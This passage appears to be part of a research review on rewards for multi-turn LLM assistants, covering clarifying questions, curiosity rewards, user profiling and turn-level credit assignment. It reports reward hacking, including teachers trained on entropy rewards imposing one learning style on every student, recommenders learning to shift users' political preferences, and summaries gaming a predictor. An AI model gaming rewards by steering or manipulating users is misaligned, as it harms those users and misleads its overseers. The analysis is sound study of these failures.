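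A reward can also cover the decision to stop asking. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, remove details from questions with known answers. For example, a case about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes a case about a patient with chest pain. During the conversation, the assistant loses 2 points for answering when it should still be asking and 0.8 for a question that addresses none of the missing details. It gains 0.8 for a question that addresses some of them and 1 for a question that addresses all of them. On the last turn, it gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer and loses 2 for asking another question. This reward discourages both guessing early and never finishing, but it also favours broad questions, because a question scores highest when it asks for all the missing details at once.

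Dai and colleagues instead subtract a small penalty for each turn from a reward that depends on how high the assistant ranks the right product among the 15. With the values they use for evaluation, moving that product up one place offsets the penalty for about five extra turns. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a later model in the same family, from 15.2% to 23.6%, in slightly shorter conversations. Its confidence changed more, with the share of conversations it ended confident and wrong falling from 53% to 19%, and the share it ended wrong but unsure rising from 32% to 58%. The model usually stopped even when it was unsure, after about eight of the 15 turns it could have used, although knowing that it is unsure should help a model decide to keep asking.

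### Matching a photograph with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They later relaxed one exclusion rule, which affected three people. The 76 participants each completed six rounds, three with untrained Qwen3-8B and three with the patient-trained version, in random order. In each of the 456 rounds, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then drew one picture.

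Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. Rounds with the trained assistant took about 7 minutes 20 seconds instead of 8 minutes 54 seconds, and their results matched the photographs more closely.

Pranav M R and colleagues measured the match by using a model to turn each text or picture into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists by cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar lists and has a maximum of 1. Compared with a picture made from the participant's first request, the picture made after the questions was 0.0085 closer to the target with the untrained assistant and 0.0160 closer with the trained one. For the written descriptions, the gains were 0.0177 and 0.0350. The trained assistant's questions helped about twice as much, but both improvements were small. The difference between the two assistants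 explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the pictures improved from round to round.

The advantage was also much smaller than with simulated users, about a seventh as large for pictures and a tenth as large for descriptions. This may be partly because people's own requests left less out, since half of them were at least 74 words long. The improvement is reliable over hundreds of rounds, but it could be hard to see in any one pair of pictures, and no one in the study was asked whether the pictures looked better.

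When Pranav M R and colleagues compared rounds with the same number of answers, they found advantages of 0.0141 for pictures and 0.0337 for descriptions, roughly twice the raw differences. But the assistant itself affects how many questions people answer, so the raw differences better indicate what a user would gain by switching. The adjusted analysis is more useful for showing where the advantage comes from. There was no clear difference when participants answered at most one question, and a consistent difference when they answered three to five.

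Rounds with the trained assistant were shorter because people answered fewer questions. Among rounds with the same number of answers, those with the trained assistant took an estimated two seconds longer, a difference indistinguishable from zero. People may also have spent less time waiting, since the untrained model generated about twice as much text per round, most of it private reasoning.

### What questions cost the person answering

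People answered the trained assistant less often, but they read and wrote more. For the same number of answers, its questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. A round averaged 267 words of questions and answers, compared with 195 for the untrained assistant. The untrained assistant asked things like "What color are the lanterns?", which takes a word or two to answer. One typical question from the trained assistant began "What should be included in the background", which leaves the participant to decide what is worth mentioning and then describe it.

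Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. They may also have been tired of long questions. The two explanations would call for different changes to the training, but the study didn't measure how much effort the questions took.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the agent for questions that demand effort from the user. A question carries no penalty if the user can answer it from what they already had in mind. The penalty is 0.1 if the user has to think about the question and then can't answer, and 0.5 if they would have to look something up or inspect the code. A conversation with only easy questions earns a bonus of 0.05.

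They tested this on a task where the assistant must find which functions in a program need changing. Before training, 44% of conversations required little effort from the user. A wrong answer given without asking counted as high effort, because the user would have to find and fix the mistake. After training on task success alone, the share of low-effort conversations was 42%. With the full reward, which also covered users' preferences about how the assistant should communicate, it was 76%, and the task score was almost the same (56.3 against 56.8).

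Clarifying questions can also make users review recommendations less carefully, and users may not notice this. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and planted mistakes in some of the assistant's recommendations. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions. They felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other participants, but they spent less time reviewing each recommendation (55 seconds rather than 81) and accepted more of them unchanged. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among participants who had answered no questions.

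The mistakes were easy to check. For example, someone might say that the lock must be installed within a week, then answer a question about whether to install it themselves. The recommendation would respect that answer but involve a two-week wait. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the mistake concerned a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when it concerned another part. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because answering the questions led to recommendations that suited people better. The design doesn't separate that benefit from the effect of merely being asked.

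The recovered-utility reward has the same gap. It covers only the details that the researchers hid. The assistant is instructed to keep everything the user stated, but its score doesn't fall if it drops a stated detail while recovering a hidden one. According to Zheng and colleagues' results, users who have just answered questions are also less likely to ask for a correction.

### When there is no photograph to match

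Participants in the picture study could look at the target throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are often different. A user may be unsure what they want, change their mind, be happy with several versions, or want the assistant to make some of the choices.

The training does not cover the paper's example of a breakfast picture for a furniture catalogue. Every picture in training has the same purpose, to match a photograph. Even the optional weights estimate how much a fact changes the image, not how much the user cares about it. The model can learn what people tend to mention when they describe photographs, but a furniture seller may need other details.

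A fixed target also leaves no room for preferences that form during the conversation. If the description omits a detail, the simulated user never forms a preference about it. A real person might not know what they want until they see a draft, but this system produces its only picture at the end. In DiscoverLLM, Kim and colleagues allow for this by giving the assistant a point for each preference that the simulated user discovers during a turn, whether through a question or a draft, and subtracting a penalty for long replies.

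But those preferences also exist before the conversation starts, as a tree of increasingly specific wishes for the assistant to uncover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people instead form their preferences during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Their simulated users also never abandon a preference, though that may be a minor problem for short writing tasks. Kim and colleagues found a true reversal in only four of 75 conversations with real people.

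*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* simulates users who change their minds. The researchers take a task with a checkable answer as the user's final request, then write earlier requests that lead up to it. This lets them score the last turn automatically, but the user ends up wanting the same thing whatever the assistant says.

Setting the target in advance makes it possible to calculate these rewards. If the conversation changes what the user wants, there isn't one correct list of missing details. Asking "Should there be birds?" might persuade a user to add birds they would never have thought of. But a participant looking at a photograph just checks whether it has birds, so a leading question does no harm. A reward based on matching the photograph therefore gives the assistant no reason to avoid leading questions.

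## Rewarding the assistant for learning who the user is

The assistant in the picture study was scored only on its final description, so a good first question earned no credit until the conversation ended. CURIO, a method from Wan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), adds a "curiosity reward" after every turn, based on how much that turn revealed about the user.

Training uses four language models. The assistant talks to a simulated user, whose type the researchers have chosen, and a reward model scores the finished conversation. The fourth model, a classifier, reads the conversation after each exchange and assigns a probability to each possible user type. The curiosity reward depends on how those probabilities change. The classifier is needed only to compute rewards, so the trained assistant can work without it.

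Suppose a student learns best from stories, and the classifier starts with a probability of 0.5 each for stories and hands-on activities. The teacher asks what the student liked about the last lesson, and the student retells a story from it. The classifier then raises the probability for stories to 0.9, where it stays for the rest of the lesson.

### Paying for improvement or for accuracy

One way to reward the teacher is to give it, at each turn, the increase in the probability of the true type. The good question gets 0.4, and later turns get nothing because the probability no longer changes. Another way is to give it, at each turn, the amount by which that probability exceeds a blind guess, which is 0.5 with two types. The question still gets 0.4, but so does every later turn. After five turns the total is 2.0 instead of 0.4, although only the first turn gave the classifier new information.

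A teacher who can decide when the lesson ends therefore gains by prolonging it. If the length is fixed, rewarding accuracy encourages the teacher to learn about the student early, which is more sensible. But the bonuses still add up, and their total can exceed the reward for teaching the subject well.

Paying for improvement is a case of potential-based reward shaping. The potential, Φ, is a number attached to each situation, here the probability that the classifier gives to the true type. The bonus for a turn is

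bonus = γ × Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. (The sums above used γ = 1.) A theorem from 1999 states that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. The proof is to add up the bonuses, discounting each one:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the starting potential remains, and because it is set before the assistant has written anything, it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

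With γ = 0.95, the teacher's good question receives a reward of 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.355. Each later turn at 0.9 receives −0.045, so the discounted total over an endless conversation, including the question, is −0.5. A teacher who never learns anything receives −0.025 every turn, which gives the same discounted total. The good question brings reward sooner but doesn't increase the long-run total.

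The theorem holds only if the bonus uses the same discount factor as the main reward, the potential depends only on the current situation, and its value stays within bounds. The sum must also run forever with γ below 1, or else the potential must have the same value wherever a conversation ends. Wan and colleagues state the theorem for an endless discounted sum, but they capped their training conversations at 10 turns in one task and 6 in the other. When a conversation stops, no later term cancels the last potential, so the assistant keeps some bonus for leaving the classifier with good information, which is the 0.4 in the first example.

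This probably does little harm when a good result requires knowing the user, but it means the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiments. A developer could restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the end. The reward on the final turn would then cancel everything the assistant had earned for learning about the user, and the bonus would only indicate which turns had helped. Wan and colleagues hope for roughly this effect, since they suggest that shaping makes a good policy easier to find. But the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and training may produce quite a different one.

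A cruder precaution is to keep the bonus small and give it only near the start. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) tested this in a health-coaching simulator with hidden user types. A small early bonus for information gain helped the coach identify users' traits faster and raised the rate at which users reached their goals.

### What each reward does with a wrong guess

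Wan and colleagues compare several potentials. Accuracy is the probability the classifier gives to the user's true type, and log accuracy is the logarithm of that probability. A third kind uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every type the same probability and zero when it is certain, so rewarding a drop in entropy rewards certainty, regardless of the user's true type.

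Suppose a different teacher asks nothing and simply gives every student hands-on lessons. The classifier reads the whole transcript, including the teacher's side, and takes a lesson full of experiments as a sign of a hands-on student. It moves from 0.5 to 0.9 for "hands-on" every time, and it is right about half the students. These are the payments for the change, with γ = 1 and natural logarithms:

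| Reward | Student really is hands-on | Student prefers stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Improvement in log accuracy | +0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| Reduction in entropy | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.37 |

A teacher that claims to be certain about the user without finding out gets the same entropy reward as one that does find out. Under the accuracy reward, this bluff neither gains nor loses on average. Under log accuracy, it is penalized heavily, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability assigned to the truth approaches zero.

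The accuracy reward is less safe than the table suggests if one type of user is more common. Suppose 70% of students are hands-on and the classifier starts at 0.7 for that type. If the teacher adds no information, the average probability of the true type is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the teacher pushes the classifier to 0.9 for hands-on with every student, the average rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. So the accuracy reward favors treating everybody as the majority type, even though it checks every guess against the truth. Log accuracy penalizes this, since its average falls from −0.61 to −0.76. This matters because Wan and colleagues give the imbalance between groups of users as one reason ordinary training personalizes badly, since a model can score well by suiting the largest group and never explore what the others want.

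Taking the logarithm also changes which improvements earn the most reward. Raising the probability of the true type from 0.1 to 0.3 earns 1.10, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 earns 0.25. The accuracy reward is 0.2 in both cases. Log accuracy therefore rewards correcting a serious misunderstanding much more than confirming what is already fairly clear. However, it has no lower bound, so the theorem's boundedness condition holds only if the classifier never assigns the true type a probability too close to zero.

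### Recommending exercise and teaching a lesson

In the first experiment, the assistant acts as a health advisor. It questions a simulated user over several turns and then recommends one exercise strategy. It succeeds if that strategy is the right one for the user's hidden profile. A model trained only on example conversations succeeded 54% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of the conversation raised this to 68.5%, and Wan and colleagues reached 87.5% with their best curiosity reward.

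They suspect that the model without a curiosity reward did worse with new users because it had memorized which strategies went with which superficial details in training. The comparison is fair because the end reward already depended on the right strategy for each user. But the setting is also the most favourable one for a curiosity reward, because the assistant has little left to do once it knows the user's profile.

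In the teaching task, the assistant teaches a topic to a simulated student who has a preferred style of learning. A good lesson has to suit that style, be coherent and cover the material. Google's Gemini compared lessons from each curiosity-trained model with lessons from a baseline trained on the end reward alone. It separately judged how well the lessons suited the student's true preference and how good the conversation was. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won.

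| Curiosity reward | Wins on personalization (%) | Wins on conversation quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, paid every turn | 92 | 13 |
| Improvement in accuracy | 57 | 28 |
| Improvement in log accuracy | 76 | 54 |

Rewarding accuracy at every turn produced the most personalized lessons but by far the worst ones, which is consistent with how the bonuses add up over turns. The second row is harder to explain. Both improvement rewards have the form that the theorem covers, so neither should change which policy is best, yet one did badly on quality and the other did not. The theorem's guarantee about the best policy did not prevent training from producing a worse one. Log accuracy penalizes bluffing more, which may partly explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't test this.

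In the paper's revised figures, the log-accuracy model's conversations have only a narrow lead over the baseline's, although Wan and colleagues describe them as significantly better. All six percentages, as published, are consistent with a total of 316 comparisons, and a model no better than the baseline could win 54% of that many by luck. It is safer to conclude that log accuracy made lessons more personal without visibly reducing their quality.

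The wins on personalization are also partly due to a weak baseline. The end reward in this task did not depend on which style the student preferred, so training gave the baseline no incentive to adapt. It converged on what Wan and colleagues call a "role-playing video" style, a blend that matched neither kind of student but scored well with the reward model. Only the curiosity rewards based on accuracy carried information about each student's true preference. Part of their advantage may come from that information, and would have appeared if the end reward had used it instead.

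### Steering the student towards one type

Wan and colleagues also trained teachers on the entropy rewards. These teachers did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. One kept insisting on hands-on activities even though the student had said they liked stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". On their interpretation, the teacher had learned to make the classifier classify every student as the same type, whatever the student was really like.

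This is the bluff from the table above, and training could easily find it. Early on, some lessons lean towards experiments by chance, and the classifier becomes confident sooner in those. They get more reward, so the model gives more of them. A student who objects makes the classifier less sure, which lowers the reward, but the model can recover it by pressing on until the objection is a small part of the transcript. The reward doesn't distinguish this from good listening, because both leave the classifier certain.

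An average can hide the problem when half the students happen to like the style the teacher imposes. Their good results offset the others' bad ones, and only a breakdown by student type shows who is doing badly. Ozolcer and Bae saw a similar pattern in a pilot of a health coach with seven real users, separate from their simulation. Their analysis of 280 rated turns suggested that using tools heavily with everyone would raise the average rating but harm some users, most notably those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. With only seven users, such a subgroup is tiny, so the result is more a reason to check subgroups than evidence about health coaching.

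The simulated student's type was fixed, so the teacher could change only how the student looked to the classifier. A real student might give in, or come to like experiments after weeks of nothing else. The classifier would then be right, and the teacher would have made it right by changing the student. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) studies that possibility with simulated users whose political preferences shift in response to what a recommender shows them. The recommender learned to exploit those shifts. A crude policy that didn't rely on them earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept arriving at the one that did, and it carried over to kinds of users absent from training. So a system may learn to change people even when it could do about as well without it. (Manipulation to win a user's approval is a related problem with a different reward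 behind it.)

### Where the truth comes from

Checking the classifier's prediction against the student's true type removes most of the reward for bluffing. A teacher who insists on experiments can still make the classifier certain that the student prefers them, but if the student actually prefers stories, the teacher now loses 0.4 in reward, or 1.61 with the logarithm. To earn reward reliably, the teacher has to let the student's answers determine how the prediction changes.

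This check is easy in a simulation, because the researchers write down the user's type before the conversation starts. With real students, the developer doesn't know the type in advance. A developer could ask them how they learn best, but many wouldn't know, and some would make up an answer. The developer could also look at what they choose later, but the assistant has influenced those choices. If a student has had only hands-on lessons, for example, their record will be full of hands-on lessons whether or not they learn best that way.

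A company that continued training on live conversations could still compute the entropy reward, which needs only the classifier. It couldn't compute the accuracy rewards without a substitute for the true labels. The entropy reward is therefore the easiest to use with real people, but it is also the one that produced controlling behaviour. The alternative is to do all the curiosity training in simulation, where the labels exist, and stop using the reward once the assistant is released. This avoids the problem only to the extent that the simulated users resemble real ones.

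People's actions are the obvious substitute for a label, but relying on them can give a lopsided picture of the person. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to write summaries of users from several kinds of data. One of the rewards was the log probability that a predictor assigned to the correct label after reading the summary. This reward, which resembles log accuracy, was especially prone to reward hacking. The summaries concentrated on users' past activities and left out most of the other material, because the activities raised the predictor's confidence most. Checking against the correct label keeps false descriptions from scoring well, but a summary could be accurate and still omit things about the user that the labels don't cover.

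### Writing the profile down

In CURIO, a separate classifier makes the guess about the user. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) presents RLPA, a method that trains the assistant to write its own profile of the user with each reply. The profile has ten categories, including age, interests, occupation, marital status and family background. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, behaves like a stranger who has just accepted a friend request. It is curt at first and is allowed to reveal at most 15% of its profile in one message.

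The assistant receives two rewards each turn. The profile reward measures the match between the written profile and the true one:

profile reward = 2 × (number of correct entries) ÷ (entries written + entries in the true profile)

If the true profile has ten entries and the assistant has written four, three of them correct, the reward is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. The formula penalizes wrong entries, which discourages filling the profile with nonsense, but it still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. Another entry raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, which here is about 21%. Guessing that the user is divorced would raise the expected reward even if the guess were wrong three times in four. The profile doesn't include probabilities, so a hunch looks the same as something the user said outright.

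The reward also counts every entry equally, whether or not it affects the reply. It leaves the second reward to make the information useful.

That second reward comes from a judge, also GPT-4o-mini, which scores how well the reply suits the profile. The judge is told to imagine being the user and decide whether to keep chatting. The reply earns 1 if it is natural, relevant, logical, interesting and informative, and 0 otherwise. In one example from the instructions, a food blogger's soufflé has failed, and a reply explaining the likely causes, such as badly beaten egg whites, gets 0 because it reads like an article. A blogger who wanted to rescue the recipe might have preferred that reply. The judge marks down shallow praise, which gives some protection against flattery, but wanting to keep chatting is still closer to a measure of the user's satisfaction than of what is good for them.

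Zhao and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together on 74 new simulated users. The average scores over ten turns were 73.4 with both rewards, 66.2 with the response reward alone and 45.5 with the profile reward alone. An assistant can therefore get better at describing a user without responding to them any better. The score of the model trained with the profile reward alone fell from 41.9 in the first turn to 37.8 in the tenth, even though the user had revealed more by then.

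The comparison favours the response reward, because GPT-4o grades the test with the same instructions that the training judge had. Adding the profile reward raised the score by a further seven points, which is more telling because the test doesn't assess the profile. The overall result is strong for a three-billion-parameter model that scored 8 before training. According to the paper's abstract, the model surpasses GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's average was slightly higher both on this test (74.6) and on one with unfamiliar kinds of profile (54.7 against 52.7).

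An assistant with an explicit profile of the user can also update it when the user's preferences change. CURIO assumes the user's type stays fixed. When Zhao and colleagues changed the simulated user's preferences at the sixth turn, their model scored 70.3 on that turn and 82.4 by the ninth. A model trained with DPO fell from 71.6 to 25.7 and recovered little.

Zhao and colleagues warn that such a system could infer political views or health conditions without consent, and that others could use the profiles for manipulation or surveillance. They propose letting users inspect and correct their profiles. Corrections would also supply some of the true labels that are missing outside simulation. For example, a user who deletes "prefers hands-on lessons" provides a label that a classifier couldn't. The labels would be incomplete, because users will overlook some errors and won't always know whether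 an entry is wrong.

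## Deciding which turn earned the outcome

A curiosity reward credits a turn for what it reveals about the user. Assistants also have to act on what they learn, and a final score doesn't show which of their actions helped.

Suppose a customer tells a phone company's assistant that their mobile data is slow. The assistant asks for their number and finds the account. It then blames the data allowance and offers to sell them more, although they have plenty left. The customer objects, so the assistant apologises and asks them to check their network setting. The phone is set to use only 2G, and the data is fast again once the customer changes this. If half of the attempts at this request succeed, GRPO gives every word the assistant wrote an advantage of +1, including the mistaken offer.

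This should even out over many conversations, but users also add noise. The same question can get a clear answer in one attempt and a vague one in the next, so the outcome can change even when the assistant does the same thing.

### The user's next message as evidence

The customer's objection shows roughly where the conversation went wrong. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) uses such reactions in a method called feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA). The method divides each conversation at the user's messages. It treats everything the assistant does between two of them, which may include several tool calls, as one stretch of work, and uses the user's next message as evidence about that stretch.

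The simulated user also labels what it is doing in each message, and the assistant never sees the label. The stretch gets +1 if the user agrees, supplies a requested fact or ends the conversation satisfied, and −1 if it asks for an explanation, challenges a solution or changes its mind. Vague replies and malformed output count as 0.

FACA then turns each number into a reaction advantage, as GRPO does with outcomes, by comparing, say, the second stretches of all the attempts that got that far. The result goes into a sum:

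credit for a stretch = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

Suppose the assistant makes four attempts at the slow-data request, and the conversation above is the first. The table shows the credit for the second stretch, where the assistant offered more data in the first attempt.

| Attempt | User's reaction | Outcome | Outcome advantage | Reaction advantage | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
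| 1 | Objects (−1) | Success | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Agrees (+1) | Success | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 3 | Agrees (+1) | Failure | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Objects (−1) | Failure | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

In the first stretch, all four customers gave their number when asked. Their reactions don't differ, so they add nothing to the credit for the question in attempt 1, which stays at +1. If the third stretch goes well in attempts 1 and 2 and badly in the other two, the repair in attempt 1 gets +1.5. The question, the mistake and the repair then receive +1, +0.5 and +1.5 instead of +1 each.

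In this group, the mistake still has positive credit, so training makes it more likely, though less strongly. But if three of the four attempts had succeeded and only this customer had objected, the credit for the mistake would be about −0.29, and training would discourage it.

Reactions matter most when every attempt has the same outcome, because the outcome advantages are then all zero. When Zhao and colleagues trained their two models, this happened in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one. In most of those groups every attempt had failed, so the assistant was learning from favourable reactions in conversations that never solved the user's problem.

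### Where the gains came from

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on simulated airline and retail customers from τ-bench. In this benchmark, the assistant uses tools to change bookings and orders, and a program checks the final state of the database. The control models had the same simulated users, starting point and settings, but their training ignored the reaction labels. Zhao and colleagues ran each version three times and tested the models on nine task sets from three editions of the benchmark.

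FACA raised the average success rate by 5.91 percentage points at 8B and 10.22 at 14B. It did better in all three pairs of runs at both sizes, but its effect varied widely between tasks.

| Test set | 8B, outcome only (%) | 8B, FACA (%) | 14B, outcome only (%) | 14B, FACA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, second edition | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Telecom, third edition | 29.8 | 53.5 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
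| Retail, first edition | 52.2 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| Retail, second edition | 46.5 | 54.4 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| Average of all nine sets | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |

The two Telecom sets account for about two-thirds of the gain at 8B and nearly all of it at 14B, where the other seven sets improved by an average of only 0.4 points. Some retail results got worse, even though retail was one of the two training subjects. On the first edition's retail tasks, the 8B model with FACA scored below the original Qwen3's 47%.

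Telecom tasks are unusual because only the customer can do things like turn off airplane mode, so the assistant has to talk them through it (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). Zhao and colleagues suggest that customers' reactions are more informative in these tasks, since the customer often reports in the next message whether the last step worked. An airline passenger, by contrast, can't see whether the assistant has changed the database correctly.

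That explanation is incomplete, because the training included no Telecom conversations and so no customer's report about a phone ever earned the assistant any credit. Whatever helped must have carried over from airline and retail customers. A comparison of two of the 14B models gives a better clue. On the second edition, the FACA model solved 73 Telecom tasks that the control did not, and in 68 of them the control had reached the benchmark's error limit. In one example, both models tried to operate the customer's phone with tools they didn't have. After two rejected tool calls, the FACA model asked the customer to make the changes. The control got the same settings changed, but its fifth rejected call ended the conversation just before the final speed test. Asking customers to do what the assistant can't is a useful habit, though how much it helps the score depends on the error limit.

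Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the reactions mattered, using one 8B run for each condition. The model trained with reactions averaged 39.4% overall and 47.4% on Telecom, compared with 34.7% and 30.3% for the model trained on outcomes alone. Shifting each reaction by one stretch removed the gain (33.9% and 29.4%), as did randomising whether reactions were good or bad (32.7% and 26.3%). Reversing the sign, so that objections earned credit, lowered the overall average to 15.1%. This is good evidence that both the content and the timing of a reaction matter.

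In each of the three 8B runs, however, the published successes on the two Telecom sets add up to exactly 108 with FACA and 69 without it. These identical totals are surprising for models trained separately, and they make an independent replication more important.

### When an objection isn't the assistant's fault

A customer may well object to a correct answer, such as a refusal to grant a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The refusal then gets −1, whereas wrongly granting the refund would get +1. The outcome reward normally corrects this, because the wrong refund leaves the database in the wrong state. But if every attempt in the group fails, the outcome advantages are zero, so the wrong refund keeps its credit.

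Customers can also agree to a mistake they can't see, such as a booking in the wrong fare class. If they notice two messages later, FACA assigns the blame to whatever the assistant did just before they complained, because it doesn't carry reactions further back. A customer's change of mind also counts against the assistant, even if the assistant didn't cause it.

Simulated users also make mistakes. When Barres and colleagues had people review conversations, they found errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of Telecom ones. Most of these errors didn't prevent the assistant from completing the task, but even those could produce a misleading label. Zhao and colleagues used a different model to play the customer, so its error rate may differ. Serious errors seem rarer in newer tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) found errors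 that could block the task in only 4 of 194 conversations.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a more persistent fault, in which a simulated user inherits someone's irritation with an earlier assistant and keeps requesting corrections to work that already meets their requirements. Comparing attempts partly protects FACA from this fault, because the objections cancel out if the same irritable user makes them in every attempt.

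Real people's reactions are hard to interpret as well. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users in chat logs sometimes praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused, and that training on users' complaints gave mixed results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) disputes the idea that such feedback is mostly noise. Models fixed the problem 16 to 27% more often when they had access to real users' complaints, but LLM judges often failed to recognise the better answer. Those gains came from what the users wrote, and most of that content is lost when a method reduces a message to +1 or −1.

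FACA also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, where later bonuses cancel earlier ones and so leave the best policy unchanged. Under FACA, an assistant that asks for a fact it doesn't need, and gets it, receives +1 for that stretch, and nothing later cancels it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards of any other form may change which policy is best, unless one knows more about the task.

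Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and cap the weight at 0.5 so that outcomes have more influence than reactions. In a repeat of the 8B training, the share of favourable reactions rose from 70% in the first third to 83% in the last, mainly because users agreed with the assistant more often. Better service would have that effect, but so would proposals that are easy to agree to. It is also unclear how well the method would work outside simulation, where customers don't label their messages and a developer would have to infer the labels from the text.

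### Turn rewards from outcomes alone

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, published in March 2026 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Meta, describes a method called ITPO. The method learns from final outcomes which turns tend to appear in successful conversations, without interpreting the user's reactions.

They start with two identical copies of a language model. One, the reference, never changes. The other learns to predict outcomes, and the reward for a turn comes from comparing the two:

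turn reward = β × sum over the words in the turn of log(learned probability ÷ reference probability)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. Training adjusts the learning copy so that the sum of the rewards for all the turns is high when the conversation succeeded and low when it failed. Nobody labels individual turns. If conversations in which the assistant asks for a missing number usually succeed, the learning copy eventually assigns that question a higher probability than the reference does, so the question gets a positive reward.

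The scale of these rewards drifts during training, so the researchers also tried a normalised version that divides the final outcome among the turns:

turn's share = exp(turn reward ÷ η) ÷ sum of exp(turn reward ÷ η) over all turns

A small η gives nearly all of the outcome to the best turn, and a large one divides it almost evenly. The researchers used 0.4. With that value, if the good question, the mistake and the repair in the phone conversation have turn rewards of 0.8, 0 and 0.4, they receive 67%, 9% and 24% of the outcome. The shares always add up to the outcome, so an assistant can't increase the total by collecting pleasant reactions. The drawback is that even an excellent question gets zero when the conversation scores zero.

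The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with simulated users on three tasks. These are the results with GRPO:

| How training divides the credit | Maths accuracy (%) | Document BLEU | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for the whole conversation | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random division among turns | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Division by an LLM judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
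| Separate reward for each word | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| ITPO, normalised | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The normalised version beat the single shared reward on all three tasks. An LLM judge that divided the credit directly did nearly as well in maths and writing, so the evidence for learning the division comes mostly from the medical task, where the assistant questions a patient and then makes a diagnosis. Word-by-word rewards did especially badly there. The researchers attribute this to noise, since the reward for a given word fluctuated during training while the ranking of whole turns stabilised quickly.

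Three experts also chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The normalised version matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, but calling a strong general model throughout training would be slow and expensive.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether finding the right turn helps. When the researchers concentrated credit on steps where an automatic checker could see progress, their models did worse than when they spread the same credit evenly. Concentrating it on random steps instead was no worse. They found this on two benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and argue that the number of steps receiving credit is what matters. These results are compatible with FACA's, because FACA keeps the outcome credit on every stretch and adds to it, whereas these experiments moved credit from some steps to others.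 They are more of a concern for normalised ITPO with a small η.

### Comparing attempts with different users

Whether a score counts as good depends on what training compares it with. FACA compares the second stretch of one conversation with the second stretch of others, even if one assistant is still checking the customer's identity while another is proposing a solution. Differences between users can also distort the comparison. Suh and colleagues point out that if one attempt in a GRPO group faces an impatient user and another an easygoing one, the attempt with the impatient user will score lower for equally good replies. They therefore give the simulated user the same personality in every attempt in a group.

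*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) deals with differences between groups. The Amazon team created 128 simulated users with 32 kinds of hidden preference, four users to each kind. One is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She says she feels worn out. She wants someone to listen, and advice makes her withdraw. Other users want practical advice straight away. Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the users and scores from 0 to 1 how well each conversation satisfied the hidden preference.

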